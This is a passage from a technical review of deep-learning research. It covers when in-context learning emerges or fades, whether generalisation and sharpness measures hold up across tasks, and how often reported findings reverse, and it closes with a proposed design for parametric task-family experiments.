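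The two-state Markov chains are the clearest exception. Even with 2,048 chains in the training set, the generalising solution almost never appeared. Park and colleagues suggest that such chains are easy to memorise, since each has only two switching probabilities, whereas a ten-state chain has 90 independent ones. Generalising may also bring less benefit. If 2,048 training chains are scattered at random over all possible pairs of probabilities, a new chain will typically be about 0.01 from the nearest one, and a network that used that chain's probabilities would predict almost as well as one that inferred the true ones. A network without the generalising solution may therefore still predict new chains well.

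Park and colleagues also found that making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed by a factor of 16. Kirsch and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite, that wider networks acquire ICL more readily, but the two studies used different tasks as well as different networks. Park and colleagues conclude that it may not be feasible to make claims about ICL that hold in every setting.

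Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between two parts of their network. One memorises the labels while the other learns to look them up in the prompt. If memorising finishes first, there is little error left for the other part to correct, and ICL never develops. Memorising takes longer when there are more items. Their network had enough capacity to memorise all the items but took too long, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain its threshold, though it might in other networks.

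The theory predicts that the number of items needed for ICL grows as the prompt length to the power 1.43. In experiments the exponent was 1.41, so doubling the prompt length multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7. The theory also predicts that chance imbalances between the labels help the network acquire ICL. When the labels in a prompt are random, one is usually slightly more common, and the network first learns that this label is a slightly better guess, which leads it to start using the labels in the prompt. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every prompt to contain equal numbers of the two labels, the number of items needed rose greatly and many runs never acquired ICL.

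Near the threshold, the random seed determines whether a network acquires ICL. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, networks tended to acquire it either fairly early or not at all. Averaging over these runs would suggest a partial ability that few of the networks had.

### How similar the tasks are

A network learns less about new functions from a thousand nearly identical ones than from a thousand varied ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied how similar the training vectors were. They placed all the vectors on a sphere and drew the training ones from a cap around one pole. A half-angle of 15° gives a small cap of similar vectors, and 180° gives the whole sphere. They tested the networks on vectors near the opposite pole.

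In ten dimensions without noise, networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did almost equally well everywhere. A 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions (75% in three), so little of the sphere is left to generalise to. But the hardest test vectors were still 55° from the nearest training vector, and the ideal predictor for the cap would fail on them because its estimate always lies inside the cap.

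To see how the similarity and number of vectors interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, four for each combination of 12 angles and ten numbers of vectors from 4 to 2,048. The resulting phase diagram has three regions. With too few vectors, the networks failed on new vectors even inside the cap. With many vectors from a small cap, they generalised only within the cap. With many vectors from a large cap, they generalised to the whole sphere. The boundary of the third region is diagonal, so neither the number of vectors nor the angle alone determines where a network generalises. The regions also depend on the criterion for success, a normalised loss below 0.01.

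The 120° threshold stayed the same in three dimensions and in transformers with two, three or ten layers. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found rose with the dimension, but the two findings don't conflict because theirs concerns the number of vectors and the 120° threshold concerns their spread. Problems with more dimensions therefore need more diverse training data when diversity is measured by the number of vectors, but not when it is measured by their spread.

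Other changes did move the threshold angle. It rose to about 135° when Goddard and colleagues added noise or used yes-or-no labels as outputs. For a non-linear function, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the function's weights. All these variants had a threshold, but it was not always at 120°.

### When the ability fades

In 2023, Singh, Chan and others reported that in-context learning can emerge and then disappear if training continues long enough. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced this in a transformer with two attention layers and examined what happened inside it.

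The network saw two handwritten characters with their labels, then had to label a third, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the prompt or remember it. To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, which showed that it was using the prompt. Much later, it gave the label it had seen in training.

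The network's final strategy was a hybrid in which it used its memory of which label belonged to the character to find that label in the prompt and copy it. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance, so it had not switched to pure memory.

Both strategies use the second layer to copy a label from the prompt. The first layer determines which strategy the network follows, and it changed during training while the second stayed almost the same. The shared second layer helps explain why ICL appears at all when a better strategy later replaces it. When Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every sequence, only ICL could work, and the network got stuck on a plateau. When they gave this network the second layer of one that had already learned the hybrid strategy, it learned ICL quickly. ICL therefore developed more easily when the data also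 allowed another solution.

The researchers suspected that the hybrid replaced ICL because ICL had the harder matching problem. ICL had to match the third character with a different drawing from the same class, while the hybrid matched it with a fixed label. So they changed the data to use the same drawing in both places. With this one small change to the task, ICL persisted to the end of training instead of fading. ICL also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer, although this is weaker evidence because ICL had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

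Other experiments also found fading under some conditions and not others.

| Task family | ICL fades | ICL persists to the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | Two drawings from the same class | The same drawing twice |
| Modular functions | Six layers and 256 training functions | More training functions |
| Markov chains | A medium number of chains | A large number of chains |
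| Labelled items | Strong regularisation of the attention layer | No extra regularisation of that layer |
| Linear regression | Fewer vectors than the threshold | More vectors than the threshold |

For labelled items, whether in-context learning (ICL) lasts depends on the training method, not the task. Nguyen and Reddy found that ICL becomes less necessary as the network slowly memorises the items, and that regularisation then shrinks the weights that support ICL. Without regularisation, nothing in their model removes these weights.

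### One formula for three task families

Most of these results concern a choice between memorising and generalising, so one theory might cover them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using three settings: linear regression, classification of labelled items, and predicting the colour of the next ball from a hidden urn after seeing earlier draws. They varied the number of tasks and the length of training, and found both the diversity threshold and fading in all three settings.

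They describe the network as a weighted average of the two reference predictors, with weights that change during training:

ln(weight of memorising / weight of generalising) = γ n^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here n is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. Each predictor's complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run it and raising the compressed size to the power β. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

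At the start of training, n is small and ΔC dominates, so the network prefers the simpler, generalising predictor. As n grows, the lower loss of the memorising predictor counts for more. The two have equal weight at

n* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays this crossover because it gives the network more to memorise, which raises ΔC, and makes the two predictors more alike, which lowers ΔL. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would make the crossover come 16 times later. With few tasks, the crossover comes so early that the network seems to memorise from the start. With very many, it may come long after training ends. With an intermediate number, researchers see ICL appear and then fade.

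Wurgaft and colleagues checked the formula on 72 maps of network behaviour, which covered different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. Predicted and actual outputs had an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression, an average agreement of 0.92 for classification and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The form of the formula held across the family, but its constants depend on the task and the network.

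This is one of the better cases of a learning-dynamics claim that held when researchers changed the task, but it is still limited evidence about new tasks. Researchers had already seen the threshold in linear regression and fading in classification, so this work tested each claim in only two further settings. By the bound given earlier, two tasks without a reversal are compatible with a reversal rate as high as 78%. The three settings were also not a random sample, since they came from earlier research on ICL or resembled tasks used there.

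The formula also casts doubt on the original account of the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in the urn task, the network moved slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold is the number of tasks at which training ends before the crossover, and it should rise with longer training. Raventós and colleagues had tested for this by training their small transformer four times as long, and the threshold did not change. Their test could have missed a slow enough drift, particularly because they lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run. Longer training at a constant learning rate, on both tasks, would help settle the question.

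### Plateaus with one function class and with several

The experiments on thresholds varied the number of functions within one class, such as linear functions, whereas Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, varied the number of classes. They trained 12-layer transformers on every combination of six classes, with three seeds for each combination. Four of the classes were types of regression and two were forms of sparse parity. Unlike in the parity problems described earlier, the relevant bits change from one sequence to the next, and the network has to find them from the examples in the prompt.

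The table gives the average number of steps before the loss left its plateau. For two or three classes, each figure is an average over all combinations that include the class named at the top.

| Classes trained together | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Linear regression | Quadratic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 | 9,900 |
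| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

A network trained only on the parity of two bits learned nothing useful from its prompts in a million steps, although there were only 45 possible pairs of bits. When the training data included one other class of problems, this plateau ended after 26,500 steps on average, and with five others it ended after 2,300. The experiment on parity alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that transformers can't learn this problem in context within a million steps.

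The speed-up is even larger when measured in data. Each step still used 64 sequences in total, so with six classes only a sixth of them were linear regression. The network left the linear regression plateau after about 20,000 linear regression sequences, compared with 2.3 million when it trained on linear regression alone.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain, because single-class plateaus varied a lot between experiments. In a test where one class supplied half of the data, Kim and colleagues report that linear regression took 2,800 steps alone and 2,000 in a mixture of five classes. The mixture was still faster, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 19. The evidence for a large effect is strongest for two-bit parity, which never left its plateau in either experiment when trained alone.

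Learning in the mixtures still came suddenly after a plateau. With six classes, the plateau for linear regression lasted 1,900 steps, and learning finished 500 steps later. When linear regression was trained alone, the plateau lasted 35,600 steps, about 19 times as long, and learning took another 5,500 steps to finish.

### Why one class may create the plateau

During the plateau, the network already recognises which class a sequence belongs to and makes the best guess for that class without using the examples to identify the particular function. For two-bit parity, this gives an accuracy of about 55%. For instance, if five of the ten input bits are 1, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain exactly one 1, so guessing odd parity is right 56% of the time. To leave the plateau, the network has to start using the examples to identify the function.

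Kim and colleagues suggest that this step is largely the same for all the classes, and that training on several classes together makes it easier to learn. To test this, they trained a network on one class until it left the plateau, then switched it to another class. Its plateau on the second class was much shorter than that of a network starting from random weights. What the classes share is still unknown. Training a network first on a retrieval task that requires induction, the copying method mentioned earlier, did not significantly shorten the later plateaus, which suggests that induction is not the shared part.

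Researchers usually study one class at a time because the results are easier to interpret, but this removes other tasks that could have helped the network learn the shared step. A long plateau in these experiments may therefore come largely from isolating the class, and its length is a poor guide to how long the same ability would take to appear in a varied training set. Similarly, in the handwritten-character experiments, training plateaued when the data allowed only ICL but not when the data also allowed other solutions.

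Mixing tasks does not always shorten the plateau. Kim and colleagues also tried Regbench, where the network has to infer the rules of a randomly generated automaton (a simple machine that produces strings of symbols). Mixing it with quadratic regression shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench. They describe their finding as a general tendency, not a universal law.

Adding tasks can also make training harder if the batches are not carefully designed. He et al. found that networks struggled to learn many modular arithmetic functions at once, and that the loss usually stalled if they chose the functions and examples at random. They had to select functions in groups of four that shared values of a and b, include every function equally often in each batch and use the same inputs for all of them. Their functions all belonged to one class, so this doesn't contradict the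 results for mixtures of classes.

### From synthetic tasks to language

None of the experiments above trained a model on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues came closest, training a GPT-2 model from scratch on lists of English words. Each prompt showed the model five lists of four words, each followed by one word from that list. The model had to work out which position those words came from and pick the word in the same position from a sixth list. Trained on this task alone, it stayed on a plateau for over 180,000 steps. When they added a version with two words per list to the training, the plateau ended after 3,200 steps. A program had arranged the words at random, so the model did not learn from sentences.

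The sudden jumps in the Pythia models are some evidence that one form of ICL, repeating a sequence, appears abruptly in models trained on natural text. But repeating a sequence is much simpler than inferring a function from examples, and the Pythia study did not vary the diversity of the training text.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the variety of natural text may be one reason large language models train so successfully. This is plausible but hard to test in the same way, because text does not come divided into tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sort a large text collection into tasks or measure their diversity. Without such a measure, nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below a threshold of 16,000 tasks, or whether that threshold applies to text.

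## How often conclusions reverse

A single reversed conclusion shows that reversals happen, but not how common they are. To estimate that, we need studies that test a claim under many conditions and report all the results. The largest such studies address questions other than scaling, emergence, grokking and in-context learning.

### Measures of generalisation

A generalisation measure is a number that researchers calculate from a trained network to predict how much worse the network will do on new data than on its training data. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 of these measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. The networks classified photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) or house numbers (SVHN).

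The researchers compared two settings at a time, which differed only in the learning rate, the width or depth of the network, the number of training examples or the dataset. They called each comparison an environment. With ten networks trained on each setting, an environment contains 100 pairs of networks. A measure ranks a pair correctly if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation error, which is the gap between its test error and its training error. The share of pairs that the measure ranks wrongly is its sign-error:

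sign-error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)]

Here G and G′ are the generalisation errors of the two networks, C and C′ are their values on the measure, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Guessing would give a sign-error of 50%. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error across all environments. An invented example shows how much it can differ from the average.

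| Environment | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | 0% | 30% |
| Higher learning rate | 5% | 30% |
| Wider network | 5% | 30% |
| Three layers instead of two | 10% | 30% |
| Five layers instead of four | 100% | 30% |
| Average sign-error | 24% | 30% |
| Robust sign-error | 100% | 30% |

Measure A has the better average, but anyone who used it to choose between four and five layers would always choose wrongly.

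Some of the 24 real measures did well on average, but all of them had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that each one ranked every pair wrongly in at least one environment.

The robust sign-error can only rise as researchers add environments, so a high value doesn't mean that a measure usually fails. If a measure failed completely in 1% of environments, a study of 500 independent environments would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those failures. The results for each type of change are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed in most of the environments where the depth changed.

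Most environments changed the training setup and not the task, but the dataset also affected how reliable the measures were. When the network's depth changed, one of the better measures failed almost only on CIFAR-10. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments that used the house-number dataset, but none was reliable on both datasets.

Later studies found similar problems. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through a network. They tracked how it changed as they mislabelled more of the training images. Changing the learning rate tenfold reversed this trend but hardly affected the test error. Another measure had nearly the same value on three image datasets of very different difficulty. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*,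 tested such measures on corrupted images. For one architecture, many measures were close to chance or worse when the learning rate varied, but more reliable when the weight decay varied.

### Sharpness and test error

Many researchers expect a network to generalise better if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise:

sharpness = largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight

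Here L is the training loss, w is the list of weights, δ is a change to them and ρ limits the size of the change. If ρ is 0.002, each weight can change by up to 0.2%. Many other versions exist, including some that average the rise in loss over random changes.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether sharper networks have higher test errors. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 minus twice the sign-error if there are no ties. The table gives their results for 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs with different hyperparameters. The rows use the same models and sharpness values and differ only in the test images.

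| Test images | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | +0.08 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | −0.51 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for classifiers) | −0.58 |

With 72 models, a correlation between about −0.16 and +0.16 could easily be due to chance. The correlation for ImageNet is only just outside that range, and it is the highest of those found with the 12 versions of sharpness that the researchers tried on these models. The evidence that flatter models do better on ImageNet is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence that they do worse on three of the other test sets.

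Andriushchenko and colleagues list 456 correlations across all their groups of models, test sets and versions of sharpness. Of these, 116 are positive, 338 are negative and two are zero. Architecture made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where 27 of 48 versions of sharpness had a positive correlation for convolutional networks but none did for transformers.

The learning rate explains part of this. CLIP models fine-tuned with a higher learning rate tended to be flatter but also lost more of the features that had helped the original model with unfamiliar images. Sharpness therefore partly reflects the learning rate, and the same learning rate can help on one test set and harm on another.

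A simple linear model shows why the best version of sharpness depends on the task. In this model, one average version is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the matching worst-case version is proportional to the largest absolute coefficient. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the average version (3 against 4.5) but sharper by the worst-case version (3 against 1.5). The average version is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case version is better if they all matter about equally.

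Some evidence still supports the idea that flatter networks generalise better. Nakai and colleagues used various measures to choose the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. On a scale where 0 is the best possible choice and 1 the worst, two sharpness measures scored 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.18 for validation accuracy and 0.39 for a random choice. But a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports that regularised networks often end up sharper and still generalise better.

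### Changes to the transformer

Transformer modifications are a good source of counts because researchers have proposed so many. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested 51 variants in the same codebase. They fine-tuned pretrained models on three language tasks and separately trained models from scratch to translate English into German.

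Of the 51 variants of the standard transformer, 28 beat it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Seventeen of those 28 also beat it on translation, and the other 11 did worse. Only eight of the 28 beat it on XSum, which tests summarisation, and six beat it on all four tasks.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the tasks differ. Every variant is compared with the same baseline scores, so a baseline score that was unusually high or low by chance would affect all 51 comparisons on that task. The baseline model had 12 layers in each half. Models with 6, 8, 18 and 24 layers all beat it by 2 to 5 points on SuperGLUE, but all four did worse than it on XSum. There is no obvious reason why 12 layers would be the worst choice for one task and the best for the other, so the baseline may have scored low on SuperGLUE or high on XSum by chance.

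Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 other modifications on language models with 1.2 billion weights, and trained the baseline with three seeds to estimate the noise. They compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. After a correction for 19 comparisons, two improvements and five harmful effects remained significant.

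The results near the threshold are uncertain. When the standard deviation comes from only three runs, an ordinary t-test on one new run requires a difference of about five standard deviations, not two. The researchers also used the same training recipe throughout, which disadvantages any modification that needs a different learning rate.

They then trained 12 of the modifications in models with 3 billion weights. Nine finished training, and all nine changed the score in the same direction as before. The other three failed to train, including one of the two significant improvements, which failed with all three seeds.

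### Training algorithms

Developers of new optimisers often report that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. Many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned baseline. In one common recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

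The claims that the best new optimisers beat AdamW therefore weakened but did not reverse. The ranking among the new optimisers did change. Muon was best with smaller amounts of training data, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the standard amount. Another benchmark ranked Mars above Muon, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to that benchmark's smaller batches. Xu (2026) adds in *Survey of Optimizers* that the ranking depends on whether researchers count training data, computation, time or memory.

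*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 optimisers across different tasks, in more than 50,000 runs. The optimisers' performance varied greatly between tasks, and none was clearly the best on all of them.

The AlgoPerf competition provides the best evidence on nearby variants. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes its eight tasks, such as speech recognition and translation, and the three variants of each. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), in one part of the competition seven results (about 8%) did not count because the algorithm reached its target on the original task but not on a variant. Ignoring the variants would have changed the order of only two entrants. But the targets on the variants were not very strict, and stricter ones might have led to more failures.

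### The counts

The table combines these results with cases from scaling, emergence, grokking and in-context learning. "Weakened" includes effects too small to detect, and a dash means the results don't separate weakened claims from the others.

| Claim | Retests | What changed | Held | Weakened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measure predicts which network generalises better | 24 measures | Training settings and dataset | 0 | – | 24, each in at least one environment |
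| Sharper CLIP models make more errors | 5 | Test images | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Changes that help a transformer on SuperGLUE also help on translation | 28 | Task and pretraining | 17 | – | 11 |
| Proposed changes to the transformer improve it | 19 | Model, data and training recipe | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| A training algorithm reaches its target | About 90 | Nearby variant of the task | About 80 | – | 7 |
| Task scores improve smoothly as the loss falls | 46 | Benchmark | 18 | – | 28 weakened or reversed |
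| Performance falls as models grow | 11 | Larger models | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The better corpus for a small model is also better for a large one | 300 | Model size | About 240 | – | About 60, some within noise |
| Scores stay at chance until the loss reaches a threshold | 11 | Benchmark | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Pythia models learn a task suddenly | 3 | Task | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks generalise on a modular operation, given up to 90% of the table | 27 | Operation | 25 | 1 | 1 |
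| Networks generalise on a modular operation, given half of the table | 6 | One extra term | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| With enough training tasks, networks solve new ones in context | 5 | Task family | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the rows where only the task or the test data changed, the share of conclusions that reversed ranges from none of three to five of six.

### Why there is no single rate

An overall percentage would depend mostly on which studies it included. The 300 pairs of corpora alone would make up about half of the retests in the table.

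Researchers also chose most of the variants by hand. They added the extra terms to the modular operations because a theory predicted that these terms would prevent generalisation, so the five reversals out of six are good evidence for the theory but weak evidence about the effect of a typical change. The 11 tasks on which performance fell as models grew had won prizes for showing that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues state that their modifications are neither a complete list nor a random sample.

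Selective publication can make reversals look more or less common than they are. Suppose that 20% of retests reverse the original claim, and that researchers publish 80% of the reversals but only 20% of the retests where the claim held. Half of the published retests would be reversals. If the publication rates were swapped, only about 6% would be. A surprising reversal is probably easier to publish than a routine confirmation, but someone who has developed a new method has reason to publish the tasks on which it works. Researchers may also leave out tasks on which they found nothing.

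Many retests are near-duplicates and add little evidence. Twelve of the 27 modular operations are powers of a + b or sums of equal powers, and the network generalised on all 12 after training on the same share of the table. The 456 sharpness correlations come from only six groups of models.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close a variant is to the original task. Translation is clearly a different task from SuperGLUE, but it is harder to say whether drawings are a close variant of photographs. Counting changed parameters doesn't solve this, because adding one term to an operation can matter far more than changing several numbers.

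The wording of the claim can matter just as much. The claim that networks generalise when given up to 90% of the table failed on 2 of the 27 operations (7%). The claim that 30% is enough, which is true for addition, failed on 13 (48%).

### Which claims reverse most

In these cases, claims about the direction of a trend reversed most easily, especially when they used an indirect indicator such as sharpness or the path norm to predict performance. The indicator and performance can both depend on a third factor, such as the learning rate, and a new task can change how that factor affects performance.

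Many differences between methods are small, and the variance model predicts that conclusions will often reverse when the average effect is small compared with its variation between tasks. The large harmful effects that Zhao and colleagues found were more stable. The two harmful modifications they successfully retested in larger models were still harmful, while the order of the helpful ones changed.

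Thresholds changed in almost every retest, but most of these changes don't count as reversals. Claims about which algorithm a network learns have had too few retests to estimate how often they reverse.

Claims that a phenomenon exists held up best when they left some setting open. Networks generalised on 25 of the 27 modular operations if researchers could raise the share of the table used for training to 90%, and in-context learning appeared in four of five task families if researchers could add more training tasks. Such claims are easier to satisfy than claims that name the setting, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen in a particular training run.

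## How to build a parametric task family

Researchers can generate task variants from a parametric family instead of picking them by hand, which lets anyone see exactly how two tasks differ. It is harder to design the family so that its results could contradict the claim being tested.

### Seven steps

1. State the claim and the tasks it should cover. "Networks learn common tasks first" is too loose, because it doesn't say whether the tasks may differ in anything besides frequency. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to experiments on programs that learn from rewards, ask for a hypothesis that a result could prove false. They add that the aim should be to understand an algorithm, not to show that it is good.

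2. Write a generator with a few parameters that can change separately. This is easy to get wrong. In multitask sparse parity, as *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes it, the input has one control bit for each subtask, followed by the ordinary bits. With 50 ordinary bits, going from 10 subtasks to 100 also lengthens the input from 60 bits to 150. A researcher can avoid this by always supplying 100 control bits and leaving the unused ones at 0.

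3. Work out the best achievable loss at each setting, and what rival solutions would score. Goddard and colleagues divided each loss by the largest loss possible within that cap of training vectors. Otherwise networks trained on small caps would have looked better simply because all the vectors in a small cap are close together. They also found that these specialised networks beat ordinary least squares on short prompts, while networks trained on large caps performed much like it. Short prompts therefore help to tell the two solutions apart.

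4. Choose values on both sides of any predicted boundary. If there is no prediction, spread the values widely, usually by constant factors.

5. Tune the learning rate and other settings separately for each task. Use seeds that will not appear in the results, and choose the settings by their loss, not by whether they support the claim.

6. Hold out part of the family. Fit the explanation to some settings, then predict the results for the others before looking at them.

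7. Fix the reversal criterion before the main runs, including how large a difference has to be and what happens to runs that fail.

Theory can help with several of these steps. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) analyses a linear classifier with two inputs. One input determines the label, and the other is irrelevant and has a small variance, ε. If the irrelevant input starts with a large weight, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε before test accuracy begins to rise. If that weight starts small, the number grows only as ln(1/ε). Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau ten times as long in the first case and about 1.5 times as long in the second. A researcher who knew this would space the values of ε by factors of ten and keep the size of the starting weights fixed.

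### Four kinds of generator

| Generator | What researchers can vary | What theory provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity | Input bits, relevant bits, number of subtasks, how steeply their frequency falls | The correct answers and predicted scaling exponents | Subtasks that build on one another |
| Random Hierarchy Model | Symbols, rules per symbol, branching, levels, classes | The approximate number of training examples needed | Trees of varying shape; rules of unequal frequency |
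| Mixture of regressions | Frequency and complexity of each task | The loss that remains at each network width | Features that several tasks share |
| Formal languages | Rules, their probabilities, length of memory | The best loss, at least for simple cases such as Markov chains | Any link between the strings and facts about the world |

Michaud and colleagues used multitask sparse parity to test whether many sudden improvements can produce a smooth scaling law. The average loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of training steps, but the loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly, at different scales for different subtasks. This shows that smooth scaling can arise this way. Whether it does in language models depends partly on whether their abilities are as separate as these subtasks, where learning one does not help with learning another.

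*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model to test whether networks can learn hierarchical tasks without an exponential number of examples. The generator starts with a class label and replaces it with s symbols, using one of m rules chosen at random. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, for L levels in total. The network sees only the final string, which has s^L symbols, and has to recover the class.

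According to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), a deep network needs a number of training examples proportional to

n_c × m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. For convolutional networks, the constant of proportionality is close to one. A shallow network is thought to need a number that grows as m^(s^L). With eight classes, eight rules per symbol, two branches and three levels, the first formula gives 4,096 examples and the second about 17 million. One more level raises these to 32,768 and about 280 trillion. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) points out that this gap was originally a conjecture, based on experiments and informal arguments, and that most proofs about learning still concern networks with two or three layers or data without structure.

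For mixtures of regressions, Huang and colleagues predicted a full phase diagram. In their theory, a network keeps the features with the highest utility, so the loss left on a task is the total strength of the features it drops. Trained networks matched this prediction for 32 tasks, including some that made up as little as 0.25% of the data. Training for up to ten times as long didn't lower the loss, so the small networks hadn't just been trained too briefly. But the theory assumes that no two tasks share a feature, and each task has its own output layer. It therefore can't represent the benefit Kim and colleagues found when they trained several classes of function together.

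A formal language is a set of strings defined by rules. The Markov chains on which one-layer transformers got stuck are a simple probabilistic example, and the Random Hierarchy Model is a special case of a context-free grammar. The choice between Markov chains and context-free grammars determines what a claim can be about. A claim about how transformers learn nested structure would need a context-free grammar, which can produce correctly nested brackets with no limit on the nesting. A Markov chain with a fixed memory cannot, because a closing bracket can belong to an opening one any distance back.

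### A design with 100 runs

A parametric task family could test the claim that a network trained on two subtasks learns the more common one first. Each subtask could be a linear regression with a single feature, as in a small version of Huang and colleagues' mixture. The common subtask's feature has strength 1. The design varies the rare subtask's share of the data, q, and the strength of its feature, λ. Five values of each and four seeds per setting make 100 runs.

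The network is linear, with 800 inputs and eight hidden units, so it has room for both features. Let a be the share of a feature that the hidden units capture. If we leave out a small interference term, Huang and colleagues' equation for the gradient gives

da/dt = 4u × a(1 − a)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and u is the feature's utility. The utility is 1 − q for the common subtask and qλ for the rare one. Random starting weights capture about 8/800, or 1%, of each feature, and a reaches one half when t is about 1.15/u. We can count a subtask as learned at that point, when its loss is half of what the network would get by always predicting zero. The time to learn the rare subtask, divided by the time to learn the common one, is then

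(1 − q) / (qλ)

The table gives this ratio for each setting. The claim is true where the ratio is above 1.

| Strength of the rare subtask | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 25% | q = 33⅓% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

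The runs could show that these predictions are wrong. The equation describes plain gradient descent with small steps, but Huang and colleagues trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and Adam might change the order.

The same formulas help in choosing the run length and learning rate. The slowest subtask, with q = 10% and strength 1, takes until t = 11.5, so if training stopped at t = 5, the network would appear never to learn it. The highest utility is 6.4 in the bottom row and 0.9 in the top row, so a learning rate that works well at strength 1 may be too high at strength 16. Trying five learning rates at each setting, with one spare seed, would take another 125 runs, which is more than the experiment itself, although each run takes little compute.

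Next, we need a criterion for whether the claim holds at each setting. Random starting weights alone should make the measured ratio vary by about 16% between seeds. Averaging four seeds halves this to 8%, so an average ratio more than about 16% from a tie would be clear. We could decide in advance that the claim holds at a setting if the average ratio is above 1.17, reverses if it is below 0.85, and is undecided in between. We should estimate the seed noise from all 25 settings together, because four seeds give a poor estimate. If the predictions are right, the claim would hold at nine settings, reverse at 13 and probably remain undecided at three.

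We could hold out the 20 runs in the column for q = 25%, fit a formula to the other 80 runs and use it to predict them. According to the theory, the order in this column should change at a strength of 3. Predicting this column is fairly easy because it lies between two others. Predicting a new column at q = 5%, where the order should change at a strength of 19, would be a harder test.

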